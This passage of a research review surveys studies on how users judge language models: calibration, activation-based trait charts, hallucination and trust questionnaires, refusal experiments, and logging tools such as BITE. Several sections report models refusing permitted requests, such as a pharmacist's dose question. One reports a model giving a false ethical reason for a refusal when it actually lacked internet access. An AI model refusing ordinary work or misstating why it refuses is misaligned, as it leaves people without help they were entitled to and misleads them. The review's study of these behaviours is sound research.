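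Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence seemed to help. With GPT-3.5, users' AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.69. But Steyvers and colleagues simulated the matching afterwards by keeping only the ratings where the wording already matched, and they chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC was 0.65, so a little over half of the improvement remains. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they could know that an answer was doubtful without knowing which option was right.

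Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a related experiment with DeepSeek R1, which writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, in five groups of 25, and gave each person eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the model's answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. The paper's precision and recall figures imply these rates:

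| What participants saw with the problem | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides improve their judgement. Showing the full reasoning trace raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 2, and people who saw it judged as accurately as those who saw both sides. With about 200 judgements per group, differences of up to 10 points in overall accuracy could be due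 to chance. Still, between 41% and 47% of the answers participants accepted were wrong, not far below the 50% expected if they had accepted answers at random.

### Predicting a chatbot's character

There is no ready-made answer key for a chatbot's character, so Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, made one from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They also tested whether people judge a chatbot better when they can see scores based on these numbers.

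The 246 participants each had two sessions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. In one session its instructions told it to be a helpful assistant, and in the other a bold, opinionated character willing to play any role. Participants read the instructions and predicted how the model would rate on six traits, on scales from −10 to +10: empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), roboticness and sophistication. They then chatted freely with it for ten minutes and rated it on the same traits.

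Nobody saw any scores in the first session. For the second, the researchers assigned people at random to three groups:

- The 81 people in the control group saw only definitions of the traits.
- The 85 people in the static group saw a circular chart of scores computed from the chatbot's instructions, which did not change during the chat.
- The 80 people in the dynamic group saw the chart update after each message, along with a graph of how a trait had changed and a label naming the trait that had just moved most.

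To make the scores, the researchers used another model to write five pairs of opposing instructions for each trait, such as to respond with compassion or with detachment, and 40 questions. Llama answered every question under every instruction, which gave 400 replies per trait. After discarding replies that did not show the intended trait, they averaged the activations for each side and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction **v** in the space of possible activations. The score measures how far the activation **a**, taken at the end of the user's message, lies along that direction:

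$$s = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}$$

They rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, based on the extremes in simulated conversations.

To check the method, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 100 sets of instructions per trait, at ten levels of intensity. The intended level accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the scores. Three people, one of them an author of the study, rated 60 of these sets, and their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point on average.

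A participant's error is the typical distance between her six ratings, also rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and the reference scores:

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(\text{rating}_t-\text{score}_t)^2}$$

In the first session, predictions were off by an average of 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-playing character. Ten minutes of conversation did not make people more accurate. Their ratings after the chat were off by 0.64 and 0.69 from the chatbot's average scores over the conversation.

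In the second session, people who saw either chart made smaller errors after the chat than the control group (*d* = −0.36). The dynamic group also did better than the static group (*d* = −0.32). The charts helped mainly in sessions with the role-playing character, whose scores shifted more in simulated conversations.

These effects are small in practical terms. The first-session results imply a standard deviation of about 0.17, so a *d* of −0.36 means the error fell by about 0.06. On the original scale from −10 to +10, people who had been off by six or seven points came about half a point closer. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average error of 0.33 for the two groups with charts, but that looks like a mistake, because a participant the researchers chose as an example of low error had an error of 0.53.

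The advantage of the dynamic chart is also uncertain. It appeared when the researchers compared ratings with the average score, their main measure, but not when they compared ratings with the score at the start or end of the chat. The advantage had a *p*-value of 0.037, and the researchers did not report registering their hypotheses in advance.

Participants also rated their general ability to predict the chatbot, on a seven-point scale, before and after the study. The control group's rating rose by 0.41 and its trust by 0.27, while the rating did not rise significantly in the groups that saw charts. Karny and colleagues suggest that the charts limited overconfidence. That is plausible, but an increase in one group and no significant increase in the others does not show that the groups differed.

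The study also did not measure whether people's confidence in particular predictions was justified. The researchers use "calibration error" to mean the size of people's mistakes, but someone can be seven points off and know that she is guessing. To measure whether confidence is justified, researchers could ask participants how likely each rating is to fall within two points of the reference, then count how often it does.

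### Whether activations are a fair standard

One participant in the dynamic group asked the role-playing character for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. The participant looked at the chart but preferred to judge from the replies, found them "very kind and empathetic", and gave the highest possible empathy rating. The activation score was negative on every turn, averaging −0.38, so the study counts this rating as a large error. Yet the researchers also describe the replies as supportive in tone. If other readers would also have found them kind, the participant was right about everything a user could observe.

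Karny and colleagues chose activations because a model's text may not reveal everything that produced it. For example, a model might put pleasing the user ahead of accuracy without sounding flattering. This is a good reason to look for hidden warning signs, but a score for a hidden tendency, taken before the model writes its reply, is a poor test of whether users understood the behaviour they saw.

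The checks on the scores are inconclusive. They mainly compared the scores with the trait level requested in the instructions, and the human raters judged those instructions rather than the chatbot's replies. In simulated chats, messages written to bring out a trait moved the scores in the intended direction, but the average shift for sycophancy in the assistant was only 0.06.

The charts also showed the scores that the researchers used to grade participants' ratings. People with a chart could learn, for example, that scores near +1 were rare and make their ratings less extreme, while the control group had to guess where the chatbot fell on a scale they had never seen in use. Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not simply copy a number, because they had to combine the scores from a whole conversation. But people can do that by averaging the readings on the chart, without being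 any better at predicting what the chatbot will write.

A direction in a model's activations may also change meaning during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then gave the model a conversation about whether it was conscious, and another in which it came to describe itself as a god. The direction reversed on questions related to the conversation, so true answers scored as less factual than false ones. Scores for answers to general science questions mostly stayed the same. The reversal occurred even when another model had written the conversation.

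Lampinen and colleagues' results show that a direction found with isolated questions needs to be checked again within long conversations. They chose unusual conversations and studied factuality and ethics, so their results don't show that the empathy scores reversed in a ten-minute chat with Llama. Karny and colleagues could run this check by asking people who never saw the charts to rate the chatbot's replies. These raters would not fully share the user's view, as Chu and colleagues found in their search study, but they would provide a standard independent of the chart. Until then, Karny and colleagues' experiment is evidence that a chart helps people estimate activation scores, but only weak evidence that it helps them judge behaviour.

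### Scales of perceived reliability and trust

Many researchers have neither an answer key nor access to activations, and simply ask users how reliable a model seemed. The *System Hallucination Scale* (SHS) is a ten-item questionnaire for this purpose. A *hallucination* is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, divide the scale into five dimensions, each with a favourable and a critical statement:

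| Dimension | What the two statements cover | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Reliable facts; frequent fabrication | 0.34 |
| Source reliability | Sources that are easy to check; missing or invented sources | 0.18 |
| Logical coherence | Structured reasoning; unfounded steps | 0.31 |
| Deceptiveness | Errors that are easy to recognise; errors presented confidently | 0.09 |
| Responsiveness to guidance | Better answers on request; ignored instructions | 0.29 |

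Users rate each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The score for a dimension is the rating of the favourable statement minus the rating of the critical one, divided by 4. Scores run from −1 to 1, and higher is better on all five dimensions. If a user strongly agrees that the facts were reliable (+2) and mildly disagrees that the model often made things up (−1), the score for factual accuracy is 0.75.

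The averages come from 193 people without professional experience in AI, who each tried two of five chatbots for 15 minutes. They asked at least three questions whose answers they knew or could easily check, and at least three trick questions, such as one about the career of a chemist who never existed. Cronbach's alpha was 0.87. Müller and colleagues note that the trick questions probably lowered the scores, and that they spread the answers out, which tends to raise alpha.

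The items on deceptiveness are hard to answer after a session without visible errors. A user who noticed nothing false can't say whether false information "was easy to recognize". If she agrees that it was, she raises the model's score even though she may have missed errors. Of the five pairs of items, the deceptiveness pair also had the least consistent answers.

Müller and colleagues state that the SHS measures perceived reliability, and that users can't report errors they don't detect. For example, the conference organiser whose plan moved to a building with stairs would have rated the model highly until she discovered the stairs. Müller and colleagues propose having experts check the facts in at least 200 conversations and comparing the results with users' scores. They expect a correlation of at least 0.40 and say that the scale would need a new name or structure if the correlation fell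 below 0.20. Even a high correlation would not show that users' scores are calibrated, because every user could still be overrating the model.

The *Trust-In-LLMs Index* (TILLMI) is a questionnaire about trust in language models in general. For *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025), De Duro, Veltri and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 521 who had used a language model. They cut the questionnaire from eight statements to six, in two groups they call closeness and reliance.

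Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, used the original eight statements with 770 Italian adults. Each participant had four weekly conversations of ten turns with the same model, about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation, and rated the statements from 1 to 5 before each conversation. In this sample, a single factor with seven items worked better than two factors, and its alpha was 0.90. The structure was stable enough to compare average trust from week to week.

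The two versions differ in whether they include the statement that, although the user generally trusts a model's results, "the final word is always mine". De Duro and colleagues kept it as a sign of reliance, though they noticed that it might equally express caution. Carrillo and colleagues dropped it because it fitted poorly with the other items. A well-calibrated user could fully agree with the statement. Most of the other items, including one about trusting language models more than other people, give higher scores for unqualified trust.

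Higher scores on such a scale are therefore not always better. Suppose four users differ in how often they expect a model to be right and in how often it is:

| User | Expects the model to be right | Model is right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Ben | 80% | 50% | +30 points |
| Carla | 50% | 80% | −30 points |
| David | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Anna and Ben would probably get the same high score on a trust questionnaire, though only Anna's trust is justified. David would score lower than Ben, even though David judges his model correctly. A company could also raise trust without improving accuracy, for instance by making explanations longer or having a model guess instead of declining to answer, since users sometimes prefer a false answer to a refusal.

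TILLMI scores can't be turned into gaps like these, because an average of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean the user believes the model is right 80% of the time. Talk2AI also doesn't measure the models' accuracy. But Carrillo and colleagues have published all 3,080 conversations, so other researchers could check the factual claims in them and test whether participants trusted models less in the week after a conversation with more errors. This would work only for the first three conversations, because nobody filled in the trust scale after the fourth. Participants may also have missed the errors within that week, and some people revise their trust only after acting on a model's advice.

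## Experiments and interviews on refusals

A pharmacist making a poster about medicines that are dangerous to toddlers asks a model how many tablets of a common painkiller would poison a two-year-old. The model refuses, saying the information could cause harm. If a researcher then asked her how satisfied she was, she would probably give the lowest rating. That rating wouldn't show why she wanted the figure, whether this was her first refusal of the day or her fifth, or whether she found the figure elsewhere. Early experiments had people judge one refusal at a time. Later studies cover a series of refusals, or a whole episode from what the user expected to what they did afterwards.

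### One refusal at a time

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared four styles of refusal, first for requests beyond a model's technical abilities and then for requests its policies ruled out. Participants found brief refusals that gave no reason more frustrating and less useful than the other styles. They generally liked replies that steered them towards something else.

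Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, also varied the user's purpose. They gave 480 people in the United States eight requests each, with a motive for every request. One participant might ask for classic jokes to put in a light-hearted coffee-table book, while another asked for the same jokes to turn them into something offensive. Each participant then saw one of five pre-written replies:

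- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that pointed to related, safer information
- partial compliance, which gave general information but no details that anyone could act on
- full compliance

Participants rated the resulting 3,840 request-reply pairs on qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and ethical appropriateness. They liked full compliance best, whatever their motive. Partial compliance came next. It lowered favourable ratings, such as satisfaction, less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

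However, Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a deliberately vague reply that never mentions refusing. Some participants may have preferred it because they didn't notice that the model had held anything back. The form asked them how far the model had complied, so the data could show how many noticed. Failing to notice had no consequences for participants in this experiment, but the pharmacist might waste ten minutes asking for the number again, or print a vague warning on her poster.

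The best predictor of the ratings was how well the reply matched what participants expected. Participants reported this match on the same form as their ratings, so a halo effect may explain part of the link. They were also playing a role, so a refusal had no real consequences for them.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, bring their own requests and, as on compar:IA, vote between replies from two unnamed models. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used a trained classifier to sort the replies in almost 50,000 of these comparisons:

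| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Refusal for lack of ability or information | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when a moderation tool had flagged the request as unsafe, compared with 7% for other requests. Pasch concludes that users accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly harmful. But both models are more likely to refuse a harmful request, and a refusal is more likely to beat another refusal than an answer. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. The higher win rate for flagged requests could therefore be due to more refusals being compared with each other.

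Pasch also recommends refusals that give context or alternatives, partly because longer ethical refusals won more often. Each standard deviation of extra length raised their chance of winning by about 9 percentage points, but the gain for replies in general was about 8 points, so voters may just prefer longer replies.

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses LMArena votes to estimate how refusals affect users' choice of model. It uses a discrete choice model, which assumes that people pick the option they value most and estimates from their choices how much each feature adds to or subtracts from that value. Suppose a user values one model's answers at 8 and another's at 6, but the better model refuses half of her risky requests while the weaker one answers them all. If a refusal is worth nothing to her, the expected value on those requests is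 4 for the better model and 6 for the weaker one. She would use the better model for ordinary work and the weaker one for anything the better model might refuse.

Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that users across the market take risky requests to models that refuse less. Proprietary models give better answers but refuse more often, which lets weaker open-source models compete for these requests. Visitors to LMArena don't choose which models they get, so their votes are only indirect evidence of switching. If the estimate is right, though, a survey of a strict model's users would understate the effect of its refusals, because some users would have taken their risky requests elsewhere.

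### Two or four refusals among eighteen answers

A user who gets several refusals in one session may come to see the model as careful or as useless. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested the effect of refusal frequency with 599 people in the United States. Each person read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with a reply to each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written true and false answers to these questions in advance. Every refusal stated that the system was unable to answer, and some added that it had found too little or conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

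| Group | Refusals | True answers | False answers | Satisfaction with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 0 | 9 | 9 | – |
| Rare, without reasons | 2 | 8 | 8 | 1.23 |
| Rare, with reasons | 2 | 8 | 8 | 1.91 |
| Frequent, without reasons | 4 | 7 | 7 | 1.24 |
| Frequent, with reasons | 4 | 7 | 7 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason raised satisfaction with rare refusals by 0.68 points. The rise of 0.18 points for frequent refusals was not statistically significant. Frequency may not be the only cause of this difference, because people in the rare group read each of the two reasons once, while the frequent group read each twice. A repeated reason may lose its effect because it starts to look like a stock phrase. Researchers could test this by giving the frequent group a different reason for each of the four refusals.

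In every group that saw refusals, people were most satisfied with true answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals. They rated false answers 0.82 points less accurate than true ones on a scale from 1 to 5. The average accuracy rating for all answers was 3.50, which puts the false ones at about 3.1, just above the middle of the scale. People had more doubts about the false answers but on average didn't think they were wrong, so these results don't show that people prefer an answer they know is wrong to no answer.

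Nahar and colleagues also asked whether refusals make a system's other answers seem more reliable. They found no evidence of this, and conclude that users don't automatically take caution as a sign of good judgement. Users would have been wrong to do so in this experiment, because the systems that refused were no more accurate when they did answer. Exactly half of the answers were false in every group. To find out whether users recognise useful caution, researchers would need a system that refuses mainly when it would otherwise be wrong.

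The ratings of single replies and the verdict on the whole system did not match. The group without refusals gave its 18 answers an average satisfaction of 3.38. If two of those answers become refusals rated 1.91 and the other sixteen keep their average, the new average is

$$\frac{16 \times 3.38 + 2 \times 1.91}{18} = 3.22$$

The researchers measured 3.21, so the two refusals did not noticeably lower ratings of the other answers. The same calculation for four refusals without reasons gives 2.90, almost half a point below the group without refusals. Yet when participants rated the system at the end on 13 items, including helpfulness, likability and trustworthiness, the five groups did not differ significantly. With about 120 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. Even so, researchers might conclude that frequent refusals spoiled the experience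 if they only averaged the ratings of replies, or that refusals hardly mattered if they only asked at the end.

This series of replies differed from a natural session because the researchers supplied the questions, which were unrelated. Participants couldn't rephrase a question or explain why they needed the answer, and after a refusal they moved on to a different subject. In a real session, a refusal can hold up everything that depends on the answer.

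### From expectations to aftermath

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied refusals in conversations about mental health. They surveyed 32 people who used language models for support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They divide the experience of a refusal into five phases:

| Phase | What users described |
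|---|---|
| Expectations beforehand | One had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend, and was angry when it wouldn't discuss a subject |
| The trigger | One remarked that a single drink now made him tired, and the model said it couldn't give medical advice |
| The wording | One felt shamed by flat refusals, but preferred them to gentle changes of subject because she could recognise them |
| The referral elsewhere | One lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, while another feared that a crisis line would invade her privacy |
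| The aftermath | One later accepted the refusal, and another switched from ChatGPT to Gemini |

Partial compliance may not always be the kindest choice. The user who preferred flat refusals said that soft refusals feel gentler to newcomers, but that for people who keep using these models they become "camouflage" and make it harder to tell what is going on. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment saw each kind of refusal only once, so they had no time to become suspicious of vague replies.

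In the survey, participants read accounts of refusals and rated their psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.49 for the first minutes or hours and 4.07 for the following days, weeks or months. This suggests that a refusal is slightly harmful at first and roughly neutral later. However, the second rating was a forecast, because participants gave both ratings at the same time, about other people's experiences. Only 13 of the 32 users had been refused themselves while seeking support. The accounts came mainly from news reports and Reddit, where people are more likely to describe bad experiences, and this probably lowered both averages.

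The interviews are better evidence that opinions can change. The user who had been angry with ChatGPT said in hindsight that it "did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance". Another came to see the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help. Tang and colleagues interviewed only six users, so they can show that such changes happen but not how often.

Simulations can cover more conversations but cannot replace users' accounts. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated users who grew more hostile over a conversation, from a hesitant first remark to a direct challenge and a weary refusal to change their minds. The chatbots usually stayed polite but became repetitive or moralised rigidly, and these failures were more likely as emotions escalated. The simulation set the pace of the escalation in advance, so it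 can't show whether a better reply would have calmed a real person. The results suggest that researchers should test refusals late in a tense conversation as well as in response to a first message.

### Whether dissatisfaction counts against a refusal

Dissatisfaction is worth taking seriously partly because users know why they asked. The man who mentioned his drink was talking about getting older, and his annoyance was a sign that the model had misread him. Such misreadings may be common. In Pasch's data, 70% of ethical refusals were responses to requests that the moderation tool had not flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool probably missed some harmful requests, though.

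A refusal can also cause harm. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that when a model abruptly ends a supportive conversation with someone in severe distress, it may leave that person isolated and increase the danger the refusal was meant to reduce. In that case, the user's distress is part of the harm, even if the model was right to refuse.

People dislike justified refusals too. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred full compliance even when they were playing someone with a malicious motive, and the motive had almost no effect on the ratings. One analysis suggests that participants given malicious motives disliked refusals even more than those given harmless ones. That analysis is hard to interpret because it also adjusts for whether the model responded correctly, which in this experiment was determined by the motive and the reply.

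Suppose that 30 of 100 refusals are unjustified, and that users complain about 27 of those and 56 of the 70 justified ones. Unjustified refusals then account for 27 of the 83 complaints, or 33%, which is barely above their 30% share of all refusals. If users complained about only 21 of the justified refusals, the share would be 27 of 48, or 56%, and a complaint would be useful evidence that a refusal was unjustified. The experiment points towards the first case, though participants who only pretended to want something harmful may not react like people who really want it.

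When a model refuses because it doesn't know the answer, the alternative may be a false answer that the user would have liked better. Nahar and colleagues also measured participants' need for cognitive closure, their preference for definite answers over uncertainty. Those who scored high had a 0.41-point preference for the system that never refused, and they were worse at telling true answers from false ones. Relaxing refusals to please these users would expose them to more errors, which they are less able to notice. The researchers conclude that dissatisfaction alone doesn't justify relaxing a refusal policy.

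A rating also leaves out everyone except the user. A man who wants help reading his former partner's messages will be unhappy with a refusal, but his rating doesn't reflect her interest in keeping them private.

Users' dissatisfaction with a refusal is weak evidence about whether the model should have refused, but it can be good evidence about how it refused. When people rate a flat refusal and a refusal with a reason to the same request, any difference in ratings must come from the reply, because the case for refusing is the same. To judge whether the model should have refused, researchers need to know more about the request and the person who made it.

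### What to record about a refusal

A record needs facts like those in the pharmacist's case. After the refusal, she told the model about the poster, and it gave her general safety advice but no dose. She then looked the dose up in a reference book.

| Field | The pharmacist's entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The request and how much of it the model fulfilled | The poisonous dose for a two-year-old; none | Log |
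| The user's purpose and whether the model knew it | A safety poster; it did not know at first | User and log |
| The reason the model gave | Possible harm | Log |
| Whether the refusal was warranted | Defensible at first, less so after she explained | User and an independent rater, separately |
| What the user did next | Explained her purpose, then used a reference book | Log and user |

The first field should not depend on the user's memory, because a user who hasn't noticed a partial refusal can't report it. Someone has to compare the reply with the request instead. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) offers a coding scheme that distinguishes full, partial and no compliance. The scheme ignores any statement in the reply about whether the model is complying, because replies sometimes state a refusal and then answer the request anyway.

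It is best to record the purpose of a refused request in the user's own words. A goal she wrote down before the session may be too broad, since "finish the poster" doesn't explain every request. Researchers can then check the log to see whether she had told the model her purpose. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the model lacked this information or ignored it.

Li and colleagues sort refusals into four groups by the reason given: none, inability, the provider's policy and ethics. Two of the researchers coded 100 replies separately and agreed on every label for compliance and reason. A language model's labels then matched the final human labels in about 94% of cases, so large studies could automate much of this coding. When the researchers sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, 70% of the refusals gave ethical reasons and 23% gave no reason. Everyday sessions probably include a larger share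 of refusals for inability, which slightly outnumbered ethical refusals in Pasch's data.

The reason a model states for a refusal may not be the real one. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a model that refused to collect data from a website, saying that doing so was unethical and against OpenAI's policies, when in fact it had no internet access. A user who believed this might abandon a legitimate project when she only needed a different tool. Researchers should therefore record the stated reason as the model gave it, and add the real one only if they can establish it.

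Raters need to make at least two judgements about whether a refusal was warranted, one based on the information the model had at the time and one based on the user's actual purpose. The pharmacist's first message could have come from someone who meant to hurt a child, so a rater might defend the refusal and still agree that the pharmacist should have been given the figure. When the model responds with "I don't know", researchers can instruct it to answer anyway and check the result. If its answers to such questions are usually correct, it is refusing too often.

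A log can show whether a user responded to a refusal by rephrasing the request, explaining her purpose or moving to a related question. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) has simulated users with harmless aims respond in similar ways. Logs often end too early to show what else the user did. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked a model about buying something. In 49, the user wrote nothing relevant afterwards, and none of the other 18 showed whether the person bought anything. Researchers therefore have to ask users whether they gave up, changed their minds or opened another model after a refusal.

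The number of earlier refusals in the session and the model version are two more entries that take little effort to record. Earlier refusals matter because Nahar and colleagues found that giving a reason for a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. The model version matters because the wording of refusals changes quickly. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, compared with at most 4% for those released by early 2026.

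A record of refusals misses requests that users never made, like the question about the Los Angeles fires in the CLUE interviews. The questionnaire should therefore also ask users whether there was anything they decided not to ask.

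## Logs and follow-up questions in everyday use

Much of what decides whether a session was worthwhile happens after it ends. The conference organiser learns about the stairs when she visits the building, and the pharmacist finds her figure in a reference book. Neither has any reason to go back and tell the model. To find out about such events, researchers have to follow people through their ordinary work instead of giving them a task in a laboratory. They mostly use four instruments, often in combination:

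| Instrument | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Software in the user's browser records chats and shows short questions | Chats on a phone |
| Donated chat history | The user downloads her past conversations and gives researchers a copy | What she thought of them |
| Session diary | The user writes a few lines and gives a rating when a session ends | Sessions she didn't write up |
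| Event-triggered question | Software asks a question when something relevant happens, such as the arrival of an email | Events that leave no trace on the computer |

### Donated chat histories

European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, which for ChatGPT users includes their conversations. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries $5 each for their conversations. The conversations contained 825,672 turns, written between December 2022 and January 2026. Participants could earn another dollar by adding the list of replies they had rated in ChatGPT.

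Donors wrote most of these messages long before they knew that researchers would read them. WildChat users know from the start that their conversations will be shared, and may hold back. Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with 300 of WildChat's heaviest users and found that conversations averaged 6.0 turns among the donors and 2.6 among the WildChat users. That fits their concern that people hold back when observed, but people may also save longer work for the account that keeps their history.

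A chat history doesn't mark where one session ends and the next begins. The average donated conversation spanned 16.6 hours, presumably because people return to old conversations days later. Researchers could count a new session after every pause of, for example, 30 minutes, but that would split the session of a developer who spends 40 minutes testing an agent's code and then continues the same task.

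Chat histories also contain things that people would not tell a researcher. AI-Wrapped, the project by Fang and colleagues, is designed to analyse these histories without keeping them. Participants upload their ChatGPT or Claude history, and software removes names and other personal details. Participants can also delete any part of the history before the analysis. A language model then summarises the user's messages, under an agreement that its provider, OpenAI, stores none of the data. The researchers keep only the analysis, and each participant gets an illustrated report on their year of AI use.

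The 82 participants contributed 48,495 conversations. Some people still hesitated because they worried about being judged. Deletion and encryption can't entirely remove that worry, because imagining someone reading the chats just once is enough to make a person feel exposed.

This protection makes the results hard to check. Fang and colleagues report that the analysis flagged 73% of participants for relying too much on AI to manage their emotional and professional lives. But the software summarised every participant's history as three "red flags" and three "green flags", so even someone with sensible habits would have received three warnings. Without the conversations, nobody can check how many of the warnings were deserved. The analysis also left out the model's replies and cut messages off at 400 characters, so it can suggest what people talk about but not whether they got what they wanted.

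### A diary beside the log

Donated histories are complete but contain almost no judgements. Ge, He and colleagues (2026) collected both histories and judgements in their study of VoCa, a voice assistant that draws diagrams and writes notes on a shared screen while it talks. Eighteen people in China, all in their twenties, used it for five days for whatever they liked. At the end of each session, the researchers asked them to press a "Finish discussion" button, rate the experience from 1 to 5 and write a short reflection on whether it had helped.

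The log stored each session's transcript, the final state of the screen, and any interruptions or technical failures. Because the app attached each reflection to its session, the researchers could start from a low rating and look up what had gone wrong. They also compared sessions that the same person had rated high and low, to avoid mistaking a strict rater's low scores for bad sessions.

One participant's recollection shows what a free-form account leaves out. The participant had asked VoCa about a short-story collection and remembered clear summaries and appealing charts. When they asked for more on how the characters were related, the replies became repetitive and the charts didn't change, so they gave up and used a search engine.

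A log of VoCa could not have recorded the participant's use of the search engine. But the account leaves out how often the participant repeated the request, how long they persisted and whether the search engine had the answer. It also leaves out what they wanted the analysis for, so a reader can't tell whether the good first half was enough. A log can supply the number of attempts and the time they took. Researchers have to ask participants about the rest, and should preferably ask about the goal before the session. When participants recall a session, they may also give extra weight to the worst moment and the ending, as the peak-end rule predicts.

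Participants wrote reflections for 204 of the 251 sessions. The log also covers the other 47, which a diary alone would have missed, so researchers can check whether those sessions were shorter or had more failures than the rest. If so, the average rating is probably too high.

Most of these sessions were short, with a median of four turns, and the button didn't always show clearly where they ended. One participant dictated a to-do list and came back about 35 hours later to report two finished tasks, and the log records both exchanges as one session.

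### BITE's second rating after a related event

A reflection written at the end of a session still comes too early for the organiser. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that asks again later. It works in five steps:

1. The user chats with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in the Chrome browser. A language model sorts the conversation into one of nine topics that often lead to a decision or action, such as travel, shopping, job applications and homework. BITE ignores everything else.
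2. A small window asks the user to rate the response from 1 to 5 on six qualities: how helpful, accurate, relevant, trustworthy, clear and harmful it was. She can close the window without answering.
3. BITE stores the websites she visits afterwards, with times and page titles, on her own computer.
4. When she opens an email in Gmail, BITE checks whether it concerns the same topic and uses similar words. If so, it shows her the old conversation, asks whether it influenced what she did, and invites her to rate it again.
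5. BITE then asks whether she will share her browsing record for the period between the chat and the email, limited to relevant sites. She decides afresh each time.

Most studies ask for permission once, at the start, when participants can't know what they will later browse. BITE shows users which days and which purpose each request covers. Three of the eight people who tried it wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. Letting users decide on each request leads to more missing data, and the gaps won't be random if people refuse mainly when the subject is sensitive.

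To compare an email with a conversation, BITE divides the number of different words they share by the number of different words in both together:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

BITE asks the follow-up question only if the result is above 0.5, which is hard to reach in a long session. Suppose a conversation about a trip contains 600 different words and the hotel's confirmation email contains 150, all of which also occur in the conversation. The result is 150/600, or 0.25, so BITE would not ask the question. An email can pass only if it has more than half as many different words as the conversation, so BITE is more likely to ask about short chats. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest that future versions could compare meanings instead of words.

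An email may also be a sign that the user acted on the model's advice, but it doesn't prove it, and many consequences never appear in email.

### What eight people can show

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings. The second rating came an average of 44 hours after the first, with a median of 47.9 hours. Most gaps were fairly close to two days, which is more regular than one would expect if the timing depended only on when a matching email arrived. It is therefore unclear to what extent an event, rather than the passage of two days, prompted the second rating.

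The researchers report changes for five of the six qualities:

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Every average moved in the unfavourable direction, but only the change in trust was statistically significant. Clarity fell 29 times and never rose, but its *p*-value was 0.068. If the 29 changes were independent, such a result would be almost impossible by chance. The researchers used the Wilcoxon test, which ranks changes by size and compares the rises with the falls. Its usual approximate form gives 0.068 for four values that all fell, so the researchers probably calculated one average per person and found that only four people's averages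 for clarity changed.

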